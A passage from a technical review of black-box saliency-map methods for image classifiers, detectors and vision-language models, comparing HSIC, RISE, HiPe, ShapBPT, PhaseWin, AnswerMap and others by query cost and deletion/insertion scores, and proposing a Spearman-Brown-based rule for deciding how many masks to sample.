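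| Sobol, total index | 3,936 | 0.121 | 0.370 | 0.104 | 0.309 |

On VGG16 and MobileNetV2, HSIC also had the best deletion scores of the black-box methods, and RISE had the best insertion scores. The reported margins of error are about 0.004 for deletion and 0.01 for insertion, so the gap between HSIC and RISE on ResNet50 is about twice the margin for deletion and seven to eight times the margin for insertion.

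Doubling the number of queries for HSIC barely changed its deletion scores, so 764 queries seem to be enough on this grid. The strongest result in the paper is HSIC's speed. An explanation took 0.96 seconds, compared with 8.4 for RISE. However, the table doesn't include RISE with 764 queries, and in Sakowicz's tests RISE kept most of its quality with 1,000.

The row for Sobol attribution is weaker evidence. All eight of its scores match those in the 2021 paper to three decimals, so Novello and colleagues probably took them from there. That paper used a different number of photographs and an 11 × 11 grid.

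They also explained detections by YOLOv4, an object detector, on 1,000 photographs, with the same target score as D-RISE:

| Method | Queries | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 764 | 0.088 | 0.658 | 34 |
| D-RISE | 5,000 | 0.074 | 0.634 | 155 |
| KernelSHAP | 5,000 | 0.070 | 0.646 | 192 |

HSIC was 4.6 times as fast as D-RISE and used 6.5 times fewer queries, so the smaller budget accounts for the whole speed-up. In one photograph, the detector labelled a zebra as a cat. HSIC highlighted a real cat in the bottom right corner, while RISE and KernelSHAP gave blurry maps at every grid size tried. This illustrates well what such a map can reveal, but it is only one image.

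### Why RISE wins on insertion

Novello and colleagues attribute the split between the two tests to the shape of the maps. Deletion favours maps that pick out a few important places sharply, because removing those places makes the score collapse. Insertion rewards more spread-out maps, they argue, because these bring in useful secondary information early. As evidence, they varied HSIC's grid on MobileNetV2:

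| Grid | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0.097 | 0.402 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.092 | 0.354 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.090 | 0.340 |

Finer grids improved deletion slightly and made insertion much worse. This probably explains part of Sobol attribution's low insertion scores, since its grid was finer than RISE's. It is less clear whether grid size explains HSIC's low scores, because HSIC and RISE used the same 7 × 7 grid. RISE's blurred and shifted masks may still act like a coarser grid by keeping neighbouring pixels together in the ranking. A map's contrast doesn't affect its scores, because deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the pixels.

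The results on YOLOv4 don't fit the explanation, because there HSIC won on insertion and lost on deletion.

The lack of a sign may also contribute. Like Sobol attribution, HSIC gives a high value to any region that changes the score, including one that lowers it. If a photograph contains a cat and a dog, and the target score is the probability of "cat", the dog may get a high HSIC value because showing it lowers that probability. If so, the insertion test adds the dog early, which keeps the score down. RISE ranks the dog low, so the test adds it later.

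### Convergence to a method's own map

Both papers also measure how quickly each method settles down. Fel and colleagues made a reference map for each of 500 photographs with 10,000 queries, then computed its rank correlation with maps from fewer queries. They used EfficientNet and a 7 × 7 grid, and compared each method with its own reference:

| Queries | Sobol | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
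| 7,000 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Two details exaggerate the difference. RISE's reference map is noisy, so even a perfect RISE map would not have a correlation of 1 with it. Sobol attribution's masks come from a sequence that Fel and colleagues describe as deterministic. Unless they randomised it for each run, the map from 7,000 queries reuses 70% of the reference's queries, and the two would agree closely even if neither had converged. A fairer test would compare maps from separate sets of masks.

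Novello and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 photographs with 13,000-query references and found that HSIC converged much faster than the other two. The deletion score of HSIC's maps also varied less with the number of queries.

A high correlation shows that a map is precise, meaning that more queries would hardly change it, but not that it is correct. In the pointing game, Fel and colleagues included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. It needs no queries, is perfectly consistent and lands on the object 69.6% of the time on PASCAL VOC, but it contains no information about the network. Similarly, for the model that checks whether two eyes match, HSIC would converge quickly to 0 for each eye, although the model uses both.

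A precise map does not necessarily help its users. Fel reports that in user tests, saliency methods were good enough to reveal biases in simple cases but did little to help people understand models in complex ones.

### Independent tests from 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have since compared HSIC and RISE as baselines for newer methods. *Less is More* (2025) gave each of them 500 queries per image and tested nine models on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs each. CLIP, ImageBind and LanguageBind match images with text, and the others are ordinary classifiers:

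| Model | HSIC deletion | RISE deletion | HSIC insertion | RISE insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 0.157 | 0.162 | 0.440 | 0.535 |
| CLIP (ResNet-101) | 0.066 | 0.072 | 0.357 | 0.403 |
| ImageBind | 0.188 | 0.153 | 0.441 | 0.470 |
| LanguageBind | 0.103 | 0.115 | 0.407 | 0.475 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.087 | 0.110 | 0.445 | 0.492 |
| ViT-L | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.525 | 0.618 |
| Swin-L | 0.359 | 0.334 | 0.553 | 0.566 |
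| Vision Mamba | 0.207 | 0.201 | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| MambaVision | 0.154 | 0.142 | 0.275 | 0.294 |

RISE scored better than HSIC on insertion for all nine models. On deletion, HSIC scored better for five and worse for four, so its advantage in the original paper does not reliably extend to newer networks. Both methods used 500 queries, so I read this as good evidence that HSIC is not generally better than RISE at that budget.

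HSIC did better on a third measure, μFidelity, which measures how well the summed saliency of random sets of pixels predicts the drop in the score when those pixels are hidden. HSIC won clearly on three of the five models with published results, with 0.581 against 0.383 on ResNet-101, and nearly tied with RISE on the other two. Unlike a test of the top-ranked pixels, μFidelity depends on values across the whole map, so HSIC's lower background noise may improve its score.

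*Less is More* also includes one of the few independent tests of Sobol attribution, on spectrograms (images of sound). Sobol attribution with 2,112 queries had worse deletion and insertion scores than RISE with 500 on both models tested. On ImageBind, its insertion score was 0.143 and RISE's was 0.195. Occlusion, with about 1,000 queries, also had better deletion scores than Sobol attribution on both models.

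In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared HSIC and RISE on two networks and three sets of ImageNet photographs. RISE scored better in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the two exceptions were both on photographs that ResNet-101 had classified correctly. The tables for these networks don't give the number of queries, so readers can't judge efficiency from them.

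*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) used HSIC to check whether its findings depended on RISE. The peaks of the HSIC maps nearly always fell in areas that RISE also scored highly, and median agreement ranged from 0.889 to 0.949 across models. The paper treats HSIC as an independent method, but with binary masks both methods are based on the covariance between a region's visibility and the score, so close agreement is expected and doesn't rule out an error that both share.

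HSIC did worst on misclassified images. *Less is More* took photographs, microscope images and sounds that a model had misclassified and computed maps for the correct class. RISE had a better insertion score than HSIC in all nine comparisons, though one was almost a tie. For CLIP (ViT-L) on ImageNet, the scores were 0.183 for RISE and 0.106 for HSIC. A likely cause is that HSIC values don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, and a misclassified image often contains strong evidence against the correct class. Giving each HSIC value the sign of the region's covariance with the score would keep that evidence out of the top of the ranking and require no extra queries.

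## Choosing each query from the results so far

Many photographs contain large areas, such as sky, that don't affect the target score, yet occlusion and RISE use as many queries on these areas as on the object. An adaptive method starts with a few coarse queries and uses the rest on regions where masking changed the score. If only a small part of the image affects the score, this can save most of the query budget.

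Choosing queries from earlier results reduces the number needed, but the queries can't all run in parallel. Suppose an API takes one second per call and accepts 50 calls at once. RISE with 4,000 masks then takes 80 seconds, while 100 queries that each wait for the previous answer take 100 seconds, although they cost far less if the provider charges per call. An area that shows no effect early on usually gets no further queries, so an early miss is rarely corrected. The queries are also chosen for only one target score. One set of random masks can explain both "cow" and "sheep", but queries that zoomed in on the white sheep reveal little about the black one.

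### HiPe: halving the patches

Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, turn occlusion into a coarse-to-fine search. HiPe, short for Hierarchical Perturbation, works as follows:

1. Divide the image into a square grid. The number of cells per side is the base-2 logarithm of the image's shorter side, rounded up, which is 8 for 224 pixels. Each patch covers 2 × 2 cells, and neighbouring patches overlap by half.
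2. Replace the pixels in one patch with their mean colour and query the model. If the target score drops, add the drop to the map everywhere under the patch. Ignore any rise. Repeat for every patch.
3. Find the mid-range of the map, halfway between its lowest and highest values.
4. Double the number of cells per side. Keep only the new, smaller patches that touch a point at or above the mid-range, and return to step 2. Stop when the cells would be narrower than 4 pixels.

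For a 224-pixel image this gives three levels:

| Level | Cells per side | Patch width in pixels | Patches at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 56 | 49 |
| 2 | 16 | 28 | 225 |
| 3 | 32 | 14 | 961 |

HiPe uses at most 1,236 queries, including one for the intact image. If the score depends on one tiny spot, the second level needs about 33 queries and the third about 37, for a total of 120. Ordinary occlusion with the smallest patches would take 962. All the queries within a level can run in parallel, so HiPe needs only three rounds of queries.

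The mid-range threshold makes the search fast because one strong peak raises it for every other area. As a result, the search never refines an area whose values reach only a third of the map's maximum, and that area keeps its coarse 56-pixel score.

Cooper and colleagues tested HiPe on ResNet50. They also included Extremal Perturbation, which learns a mask by gradient descent and so isn't a black-box method in the sense used here.

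| Method | Seconds per map, MSCOCO | Pointing game, MSCOCO | Pointing game, PASCAL VOC | Insertion, MSCOCO | Deletion, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPe | 0.94 | 54.6% | 85.6% | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| RISE | 25.87 | 55.6% | 88.9% | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 53.4 | 55.7% | 86.3% | 0.63 | 0.45 |

HiPe was 25 to 28 times as fast as RISE on the two collections. It scored better on insertion but worse on deletion and in the pointing game, so the paper's claim that its maps are comparable in quality seems fair. RISE used its default of 8,000 masks, so HiPe made about 300 queries per image if both methods took the same time per query. The comparison doesn't include RISE with 300 masks, which would have been about as fast as HiPe.

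In one photograph, HiPe found a small fork that RISE and Extremal Perturbation missed. Cooper and colleagues suspect that the other two methods' fixed mask sizes were too coarse for it. They chose this example to show how much the methods can differ, so it isn't evidence of how often HiPe finds objects that the others miss.

HiPe hides one place at a time, so, like occlusion, it misses redundant regions. In the four-region example, suppose the two eyes are 100 pixels apart. No 56-pixel patch covers both, so every first-level patch over an eye leaves the score at 0.9. The patches over the mouth lower it to 0.5. The mid-range then excludes both eyes, and all later queries go to the area around the mouth.

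If the eyes are close enough for one patch to cover both, the first level records a drop of 0.4 there. The smaller patches of the next level cover one eye each and cause no drop, so occlusion with only small windows would miss the eyes. HiPe adds the levels together, so the coarse score stays on the map as a blurry but correct patch over both eyes.

The worst case is a detector that relies only on the eyes. If the eyes are far apart, every first-level drop is 0, so the mid-range of the drops is also 0. Every patch then passes the test, and HiPe uses all 1,236 queries to produce a blank map.

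### Bayesian optimisation: predicting the drop before measuring it

HiPe runs a separate sweep at each level. Bayesian optimisation instead chooses one query at a time, using a statistical model of all the results so far. Mokuwe and colleagues applied it to saliency maps in 2020 to find the part of an image most responsible for a prediction.

The statistical model, called the surrogate, predicts how much the score would drop if the window were at a position not yet tried. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby positions cause similar drops. A common choice for the covariance of the drops at two positions r pixels apart is s² exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where s is the typical size of a drop and ℓ is the distance over which drops stay similar. After some queries, the prediction for position u has the mean and variance

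μ(u) = k(u)ᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹y,

v(u) = s² − k(u)ᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹k(u),

where y lists the measured drops, K holds the covariances between the positions already queried, k(u) holds the covariances between those positions and u, and τ² is the variance of the model's answers to repeated calls.

A second rule picks the next position. One popular rule takes the position with the highest value of μ(u) + 2√v(u), which favours places where the drop is probably large or still very uncertain. For example, suppose a 64-pixel window moves along one row of a 224-pixel image. Hiding position 0 lowered the score by 0.3 and hiding position 120 didn't change it. With s = 0.2, ℓ = 40 and no noise, the surrogate gives:

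| Position | Predicted drop | Standard deviation | Drop + 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The explainer next queries position 40, which is near enough to the first hit that it may also produce a large drop, but far enough away that the result is still uncertain. When the query budget runs out, the predicted drops for all positions, including those never queried, form the saliency map.

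This suits a user who wants the single most important patch, but it is less suited to a complete map because the rule keeps returning to the strongest area. Always querying the most uncertain position would cover the image evenly. However, v(u) doesn't depend on the measured drops, so with fixed settings the explainer could choose all the positions in advance.

The result also depends on ℓ. If ℓ is much larger than the object and a query on each side of it has no effect, the surrogate predicts with high confidence that hiding the area between them has no effect either. Each query still hides only one window, so the method still misses two eyes that are too far apart to be hidden together.

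### ShapBPT: sharing credit down a tree

Redundant regions need queries in which one of them is already hidden. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, get such queries from a coarse-to-fine search by splitting the image into two parts, then splitting those parts, and so on. Let Q be the set of regions that are visible outside the part being split, and let T₁ and T₂ be its two halves. The credit for T₁ is

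½ × [f(Q and T₁) − f(Q)] + ½ × [f(Q, T₁ and T₂) − f(Q and T₂)].

T₁'s credit is the average effect of showing it with its sibling hidden and with its sibling visible. The same rule then divides this credit between T₁'s own halves, once for each state of the sibling. The final scores, called Owen values, are a variant of Shapley values in which regions join in an order that respects the tree. Like Shapley values, they add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the intact and the fully hidden image.

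If the first split for the face detector separates A and D from B and C, each half gets 0.4. The next splits give 0.4 to the mouth, 0.2 to each eye and 0 to the background, which match the Shapley values.

The tree's values can differ from Shapley values when three or more regions interact. Suppose three regions contain the same cue, and showing one or more of them raises the score by 0.6. Each has a Shapley value of 0.2. If the tree first separates one region from the other two, that region gets 0.3 and the others get 0.15 each. Two trees can therefore give different maps even with unlimited queries.

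The credit of a region d splits down the tree must be averaged over 2^d situations, because each of the d regions split off along the way can be visible or hidden. Computing the credit of every region at depth d takes on the order of 4^d queries. Following a single branch takes fewer, but still 2 + 4 + … + 2^d, which is 14 for three splits and 126 for six. ShapBPT stays within a fixed query budget by always splitting the region with the largest total credit.

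It therefore helps if a few splits are enough to isolate the object. The Partition Explainer in the SHAP library cuts each rectangle in half along its longer side, so an object in the middle of the image falls into several pieces at once. ShapBPT instead uses a binary partition tree, a structure developed for representing images at several scales. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring areas with the lowest value of

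(colour range)² × area × √perimeter,

all measured on the merged area. Here (colour range)² is the sum of the squared ranges of the colour channels. Areas of similar colour merge first, and the area term keeps the tree reasonably balanced. Building the tree takes no queries.

Rashid and colleagues compared the two trees with 100, 500 and 1,000 queries per image. They report that the colour-based tree usually converges faster and recovers object shapes better, and that the 20 participants in a user study preferred its maps. Two of their four measures compare each map with a reference outline of the object. A tree that follows colour edges has an advantage on those two measures whatever the classifier relies on, so the insertion and deletion scores better test whether its maps explain the classifier.

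The adaptive rule can overlook regions whose effects cancel out. If one half of an image contains a cat that raises the "cat" score by 0.3 and a dog that lowers it by 0.3, that half's total credit is about 0. ShapBPT then splits other parts first and may never separate the two animals.

### Greedy search for an ordering

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the ranking of the regions, so a method can search for a good order directly instead of estimating a score for each region. Greedy search tries each region alone and keeps the best one. It then tries adding each remaining region to those already kept, keeps the best addition, and repeats this step until it has ranked them all.

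With n regions, the first round compares n candidates, the second n − 1 and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 gain evaluations, or 1,225 for 49 regions. The evaluations within a round can run in parallel, but the rounds must run in sequence.

Recent versions use a two-sided score for a set S of regions:

F(S) = G(S) + G(all) − G(all except S),

where G is the target score with only the listed regions visible. The first term is high if S is enough for the prediction, and the difference between the other two is high if the prediction needs S. Each gain evaluation now takes two queries, so 49 regions take about 2,450.

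In the face detector, the second part of the score resolves a tie. With G alone, the search picks the mouth and one eye, after which the other eye and the background both add nothing. With F, the gains are:

| Round | A (mouth) | B (one eye) | C (other eye) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2, after choosing A | – | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3, after choosing A and B | – | – | 0.4 | 0 |

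The second eye now ranks above the background, because hiding it together with the first eye lowers the score.

The gains in this table are the same in every round, and each is twice the region's Shapley value. This holds whenever no more than two regions interact at a time, for the same reason that pairing each mask with its complement works so well in KernelSHAP. Sorting the regions by their first-round gains then gives the same order as the full search, using about 100 queries instead of 2,450 for 49 regions. The later rounds are useful only if three or more regions interact.

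Researchers often justify greedy search with a classic theorem that it reaches at least 63% of the best possible value when a function has diminishing returns. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this theorem can't justify greedy search on F. The values of F for a set and its complement always add up to the same total, so any redundancy within one set appears as an equal synergy in another. F can therefore have diminishing returns only if its gains are constant, as they are in the face detector, and in that case no search is needed.

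### PhaseWin: rescoring only the promising regions

After greedy search picks a region, most of the remaining gains barely change, so computing all of them again is wasteful. PhaseWin does this only at the start of each phase:

1. **Screening.** Compute the gain of every remaining region and accept the best one. Its gain becomes the reference for the phase.
2. **Pruning.** Keep regions whose gain is above a set fraction of the reference, discard those below a much smaller fraction, and leave the rest for the next phase.
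3. **Window refinement.** Sort the kept regions by their gains from step 1 and put the top 16 or 32 in a window. Recompute the gains of the leading ones, since the set has grown, and accept or postpone each one. Refill the window from the sorted list. If a recomputed gain falls too far below the reference, end the phase and return to step 1.

For instance, if the best region has a gain of 0.20 and the fractions are 50% and 5%, regions above 0.10 enter the window and regions below 0.01 are permanently excluded.

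To argue that the number of queries grows linearly with n, Gu and colleagues assume that the regions fall into a limited number of groups, such as the parts of an object. The first region from a group brings a large gain, and later ones add little. Each phase then selects a region from at least one new group until none are left, so q groups need at most q + 1 phases. With a fixed window size, the number of queries in a phase is proportional to n. The total is therefore linear in n if cutting the image more finely doesn't create more groups.

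This assumption fits the two-sided score poorly. The face detector's two eyes would form one group, but the second eye gains 0.4, as much as the first. In general, if every group has at least two regions, the fixed sum of complementary scores means the supposedly small gains add up to at least the total value of the groups. The evidence that the number of queries grows linearly is therefore mainly empirical.

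Gu and colleagues counted queries for Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a text description, with a fixed window of 16:

| Regions | 50 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2,549 | 4,133 | 10,100 |
| PhaseWin | 537 | 707 | 1,193 |

When the number of regions doubled, PhaseWin used 2.2 times as many queries and greedy search used 4 times as many, so PhaseWin's growth is close to linear over this range. However, the main experiments use a window of 32 for 100 regions, which raises PhaseWin's total to 2,853 queries.

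These are the insertion scores for images that the models handled correctly. RISE used 5,000 queries throughout:

| Model and task | Greedy queries | Greedy insertion | PhaseWin queries | PhaseWin insertion | RISE insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L), classification | 1,736 | 0.824 | 872 | 0.799 | 0.636 |
| CLIP (ResNet-101), classification | 1,737 | 0.653 | 951 | 0.598 | 0.463 |
| ResNet-101, classification | 1,744 | 0.793 | 908 | 0.767 | 0.608 |
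| Grounding DINO, 50 regions | 2,549 | 0.520 | 537 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Grounding DINO, 100 regions | 10,100 | 0.546 | 2,853 | 0.514 | 0.441 |
| Florence-2, detection | 2,548 | 0.768 | 2,184 | 0.762 | 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, captions | 2,932 | 0.628 | 1,402 | 0.616 | 0.554 |

(The classification rows aimed for 50 superpixels, but the counts suggest that the segmentation usually produced about 41.)

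PhaseWin used 14% to 79% fewer queries than greedy search. The saving was smallest on Florence-2, another model that finds described objects. Gu and colleagues attribute this to regions that become useful only in combination, which makes early gains a poor guide to later ones. Both searches beat RISE on insertion in every comparison, but insertion measures nearly the same quantity that they optimise. On deletion, RISE was slightly better than PhaseWin with 50 regions on Grounding DINO, scoring 0.040 against 0.042 (lower is better).

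Over 27,000 classification maps, PhaseWin scored an average of 4.1 points below greedy search on a scale of 0 to 100, but the gap varied widely. It exceeded 10 points in 13% of cases, which accounted for more than half of greedy search's total advantage. Gu and colleagues attribute the large gaps to superpixels that cut the evidence into pieces too small to look important on their own. Using fewer superpixels removed most of the difference for the three images with the largest gaps. Gu and colleagues also report that the average gap is within 2 points without the bad cases, but excluding a method's worst results always improves its average. A user who relies on individual maps should expect about one in eight to be clearly worse than greedy search's.

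### Starting the search from a good set

Greedy search never reconsiders its first choices, and it makes them when almost the whole image is hidden. A region that is useful only in combination with others looks worthless at that point. In their work on initialisation, Gu and colleagues therefore look for a good set of regions first and let greedy search or PhaseWin rank the rest. They propose two ways to find it, both tested with 64 superpixels:

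- **CoPAIR** merges the superpixels into 16 larger groups and queries the model on each group alone. It then tries all 91 pairs of the best 14 groups and usually keeps the best pair. A short greedy search inside that pair keeps just enough superpixels to reach 80% of its score and releases the others.
- **TRACE** shows 8 random superpixels at a time. After 32 such masks, it takes the 7 with the highest scores and makes the superpixels they contain more likely to appear in the next round. Five rounds take 160 queries, and the best mask seen becomes the starting set.

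On 100 photographs that CLIP (ViT-L) classified correctly, greedy search gave these results with different starting sets:

| Starting set | Total queries | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,112 | 0.839 | 0.108 |
| Random (three runs) | 3,691–3,742 | 0.825–0.827 | 0.129–0.143 |
| CoPAIR | 3,653 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| TRACE | 3,733 | 0.872 | 0.120 |

Greedy search has fewer regions left to rank, so the total number of queries falls. Random starting sets save about as many queries but lower the insertion score. The deletion score got worse whichever starting set was used. CoPAIR and TRACE evaluate a set only by the score when nothing else is visible, which is what insertion measures.

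Starting sets helped PhaseWin more. On CLIP (ResNet-101), CoPAIR raised PhaseWin's insertion score from 0.569 to 0.669 and reduced its queries from about 1,790 to 1,670. Greedy search without a starting set scored 0.668 with about 4,080 queries. However, PhaseWin's deletion score worsened from 0.050 to 0.078, while greedy search scored 0.046.

The evidence that TRACE benefits from adapting its masks is weaker. One round of 32 random masks gave an insertion score of 0.846, while five rounds of 8, or 40 masks in total, gave 0.841. Five rounds of 32 did better, at 0.872, but used five times as many masks as the single round. A fair test would compare those five rounds with 160 random masks drawn all at once, but the paper doesn't include one.

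TRACE can also stop after its own search and return the best mask as the explanation. Gu and colleagues tested this on questions about whether an object is in a photograph, using cases that two vision-language models had answered wrongly. TRACE searched for the 10 superpixels, out of 64, that made the correct answer most likely. Showing the model only those superpixels corrected 94% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers and 96% of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's, using about 165 queries per question. A full greedy search corrected 99% of both models' answers but used more than 4,000 queries per question.

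Such a mask shows one set of regions that works, and there may be many others. In the classification test, on average only 43% of the four highest-ranked superpixels in an eight-superpixel mask also appeared in the mask TRACE found when it searched for four.

### AnswerMap: fewer queries without adapting

*AnswerMap* reaches a much smaller budget with queries that are all fixed in advance. It asks a vision-language model one yes/no question about each row and each column of a grid. The score for a strip is

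p = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)),

where z_yes and z_no are the model's logits for the two answers. A K × K grid takes 2K queries, while occlusion needs K² + 1. The saving comes from assuming that the map is the product of a row profile and a column profile, which works for one compact object.

AnswerMap also measures whether a strip is enough by itself to support the answer, whereas occlusion measures whether the answer depends on a cell when everything else is visible. If an object appears twice, hiding one copy may not change the answer, but the model still answers a confident "yes" when shown a strip with either copy.

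**Combining grids.** Wide strips give the model context and narrow ones give precision, so AnswerMap can multiply the maps from several grids. This works best if the numbers of strips have no common factor. Grids of 3 and 5 strips share no inner boundaries, so they divide each side of the image into 3 + 5 − 1 = 7 pieces with 16 queries. Grids of 2, 4 and 8 strips take 28 queries but give only 8 pieces, because every boundary of the coarser grids is also a boundary of the finest.

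The paper tests how to spend a budget on 296 examples, again scoring each map by how far it stands out at the point the model chose:

| Grids | Queries | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 16 | 1.14 |
| 17 | 34 | 1.11 |
| 3 and 5 | 16 | 1.50 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 20 | 1.50 |
| 2, 4 and 8 | 28 | 1.25 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 | 56 | 1.25 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 | 82 | 1.27 |

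Using more than about 20 queries doesn't help. The score for combined grids falls from 1.50 to about 1.26 as finer grids are added, although the paper describes the curve as flat. That is still far better than the 0.22 of a single grid of 40 with about the same number of queries. Multiplying the maps also makes the method fragile, because one wrong "no" for a strip removes everything in that strip from the map.

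On 800 examples with Qwen3-VL-4B, occlusion on an 8 × 8 grid scored 1.04, compared with 1.36 for AnswerMap's 8 × 8 grid and 1.56 for grids of 3 and 5. A second test greyed out the eight highest-ranked cells and counted how many correct answers to questions about text in images changed:

| Model | AnswerMap, 16 queries | Occlusion, 65 queries | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53.4% | 48.8% | 8.2% |
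| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.1% | 50.3% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 45.8% | 45.0% | 7.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

On three of the four models the two methods performed almost equally, so AnswerMap found about equally important cells with a quarter of the queries. This test is also evidence that questions about strips are relevant to the original answer. Combining grids didn't help here. On Qwen3-VL-4B, grids of 3 and 5 changed 52.3% of the answers.

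A few adaptive queries could fix AnswerMap's main flaw, the false peaks that appear when two objects match the question. If two separate rows and two separate columns score highly, they cross in four cells, and the model can be shown each cell alone with four more queries. On a fine grid, a single cell may show too little for the model to recognise, so it would be safer to include some of the surrounding image.

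## Deciding how many queries to make

Most papers fix the number of queries in advance, such as 4,000 or 8,000 masks for RISE. With a method that averages random masks, the user can instead measure the sampling error for each image and stop when it is small enough. This takes no extra queries because the masks used to measure the error also go into the final map.

### A stopping procedure

1. Choose the regions, fill value and target score. Set a target for the map's agreement with an independent repeat, such as a correlation of 0.9, and a maximum number of queries.
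2. Draw two independent batches of masks, for example 500 each, and make a map from each batch.
3. Correlate the two maps, using one value per region.
4. Predict how many masks the target requires, with the formula below. If the budget allows, query about half of the missing masks, divide them between the two batches and return to step 3.
5. Stop when the agreement reaches the target or the budget runs out. Combine all the masks into one map, and report it with its agreement and the number of queries.

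It is better to check the correlation a few times than after every query. It fluctuates, so someone who checks constantly will tend to stop when it happens to be high.

### Predicting the agreement at a larger budget

With k times as many independent masks, the variance of a map's error is k times smaller (the 1/√N law). So if two maps correlate at r, two maps with k times as many masks each should correlate at

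kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910 and originally predicted how much more reliable a psychological test becomes when it has more questions. Solving it for k gives the increase needed to reach an agreement of R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)).

Suppose two maps with 500 masks each correlate at 0.40. To reach 0.9, k must be 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.1) = 13.5, or about 6,750 masks per map. The formula also shows how the returns diminish:

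| Masks per map | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted agreement | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The final map combines both batches of masks. If the maps from the two batches correlate at r, the combined map has a predicted correlation of 2r/(1 + r) with another map made from the same number of masks. Two batches of 3,375 masks whose maps correlate at 0.82 are therefore enough for a predicted correlation of 0.9, and the user doesn't have to make a second map of 6,750 masks to check.

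*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses the same correction for survey answers and adds that the square root of the result estimates the correlation with a noise-free version. A map with an agreement of 0.9 should therefore correlate at about 0.95 with the estimand. Both formulas are only approximate for rank correlations, so Pearson correlation is better for predictions.

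The first prediction is rough. With 49 regions, a correlation of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.12, so the true value could easily be 0.28 or 0.52, which would require about 11,600 and 4,200 masks respectively. Comparing the maps pixel by pixel doesn't help, because neighbouring pixels in a blurred map carry almost the same information. Shuffling the masks into new halves many times and averaging the results helps a little. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes this as common practice. The average no longer depends on one particular split, but it still depends on which masks the user drew.

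The RISE maps in *GeoXplain*, made on a grid of 18 × 36 cells, fit the formula closely. Their agreement rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024, and the formula predicts 0.67 for this 32-fold increase (k = 32, r = 0.06). However, this is one comparison of averages over a few forecasts. By the same formula, an agreement of 0.9 would take about 4,300 masks. The method masks one input variable at a time, so separate maps for temperature, humidity and pressure would take three times as many masks.

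*GeoXplain* also reports a "self-correlation" that rose from about 0.30 to 1.00 over the same range. The final value suggests that the paper compares each partial map with the finished map from the same run, which includes the partial map's masks. In theory, this comparison should give √(0.06/0.68) = 0.30 with 32 masks, which matches the reported value. Independent maps with 32 masks had a correlation of only 0.06, so judging a map by how little it changes as masks are added makes it look much more reliable than it is.

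### Why no fixed number suits every image

Petsiuk and colleagues repeated the pointing game three times, with a fixed number of masks for each network, and the results varied little. But those results are averages over thousands of photographs, which can be stable even if many individual maps change between runs.

In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with up to 32,768 masks per run, and measured the distance between the resulting ResNet-50 maps. Only 389 photographs met their criterion for convergence. Even for one that did, a photograph of a bull mastiff, 8,000 masks would not have been enough for every pair of runs to converge. The maps for a photograph of goldfish never came close to converging when the masks left half of the image visible,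 but they did converge when the masks left only 10% visible.

The figure of 389 depends on a somewhat arbitrary threshold, which Brunke and colleagues set at the most common distance between maps, so the maps for the other 611 photographs may still be useful. The figure still shows that the number of masks needed varies a lot between images.

The number depends on how large the errors are compared with the differences between regions. For example, suppose a model scores 0.1 on the hidden image and 0.9 on the intact one, the regions don't interact, and the regions that matter all contribute equally. With unblurred masks on a 7 × 7 grid, an agreement of 0.9 takes roughly:

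| Method | 5 of 49 cells matter | 40 of 49 cells matter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RISE | 4,200 masks | 150,000 masks |
| RISE with centred scores | 470 masks | 2,300 masks |

For plain RISE, 8,000 masks are nearly twice as many as the first image needs but only about a twentieth of what the second needs. The second map is nearly flat, so even small errors hide its pattern. Centring the scores makes most of the masks unnecessary for both images. Brunke and colleagues used the plain version, which may explain many of the maps that didn't converge.

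If the agreement stays near zero after a few thousand masks, the target score may hardly depend on which regions are visible. Trying another fill value, a coarser grid or a different target score is then more useful than adding more masks.

### When the masks are not independent

The formula assumes that each new mask is an independent draw, so it fails for several of the more efficient methods.

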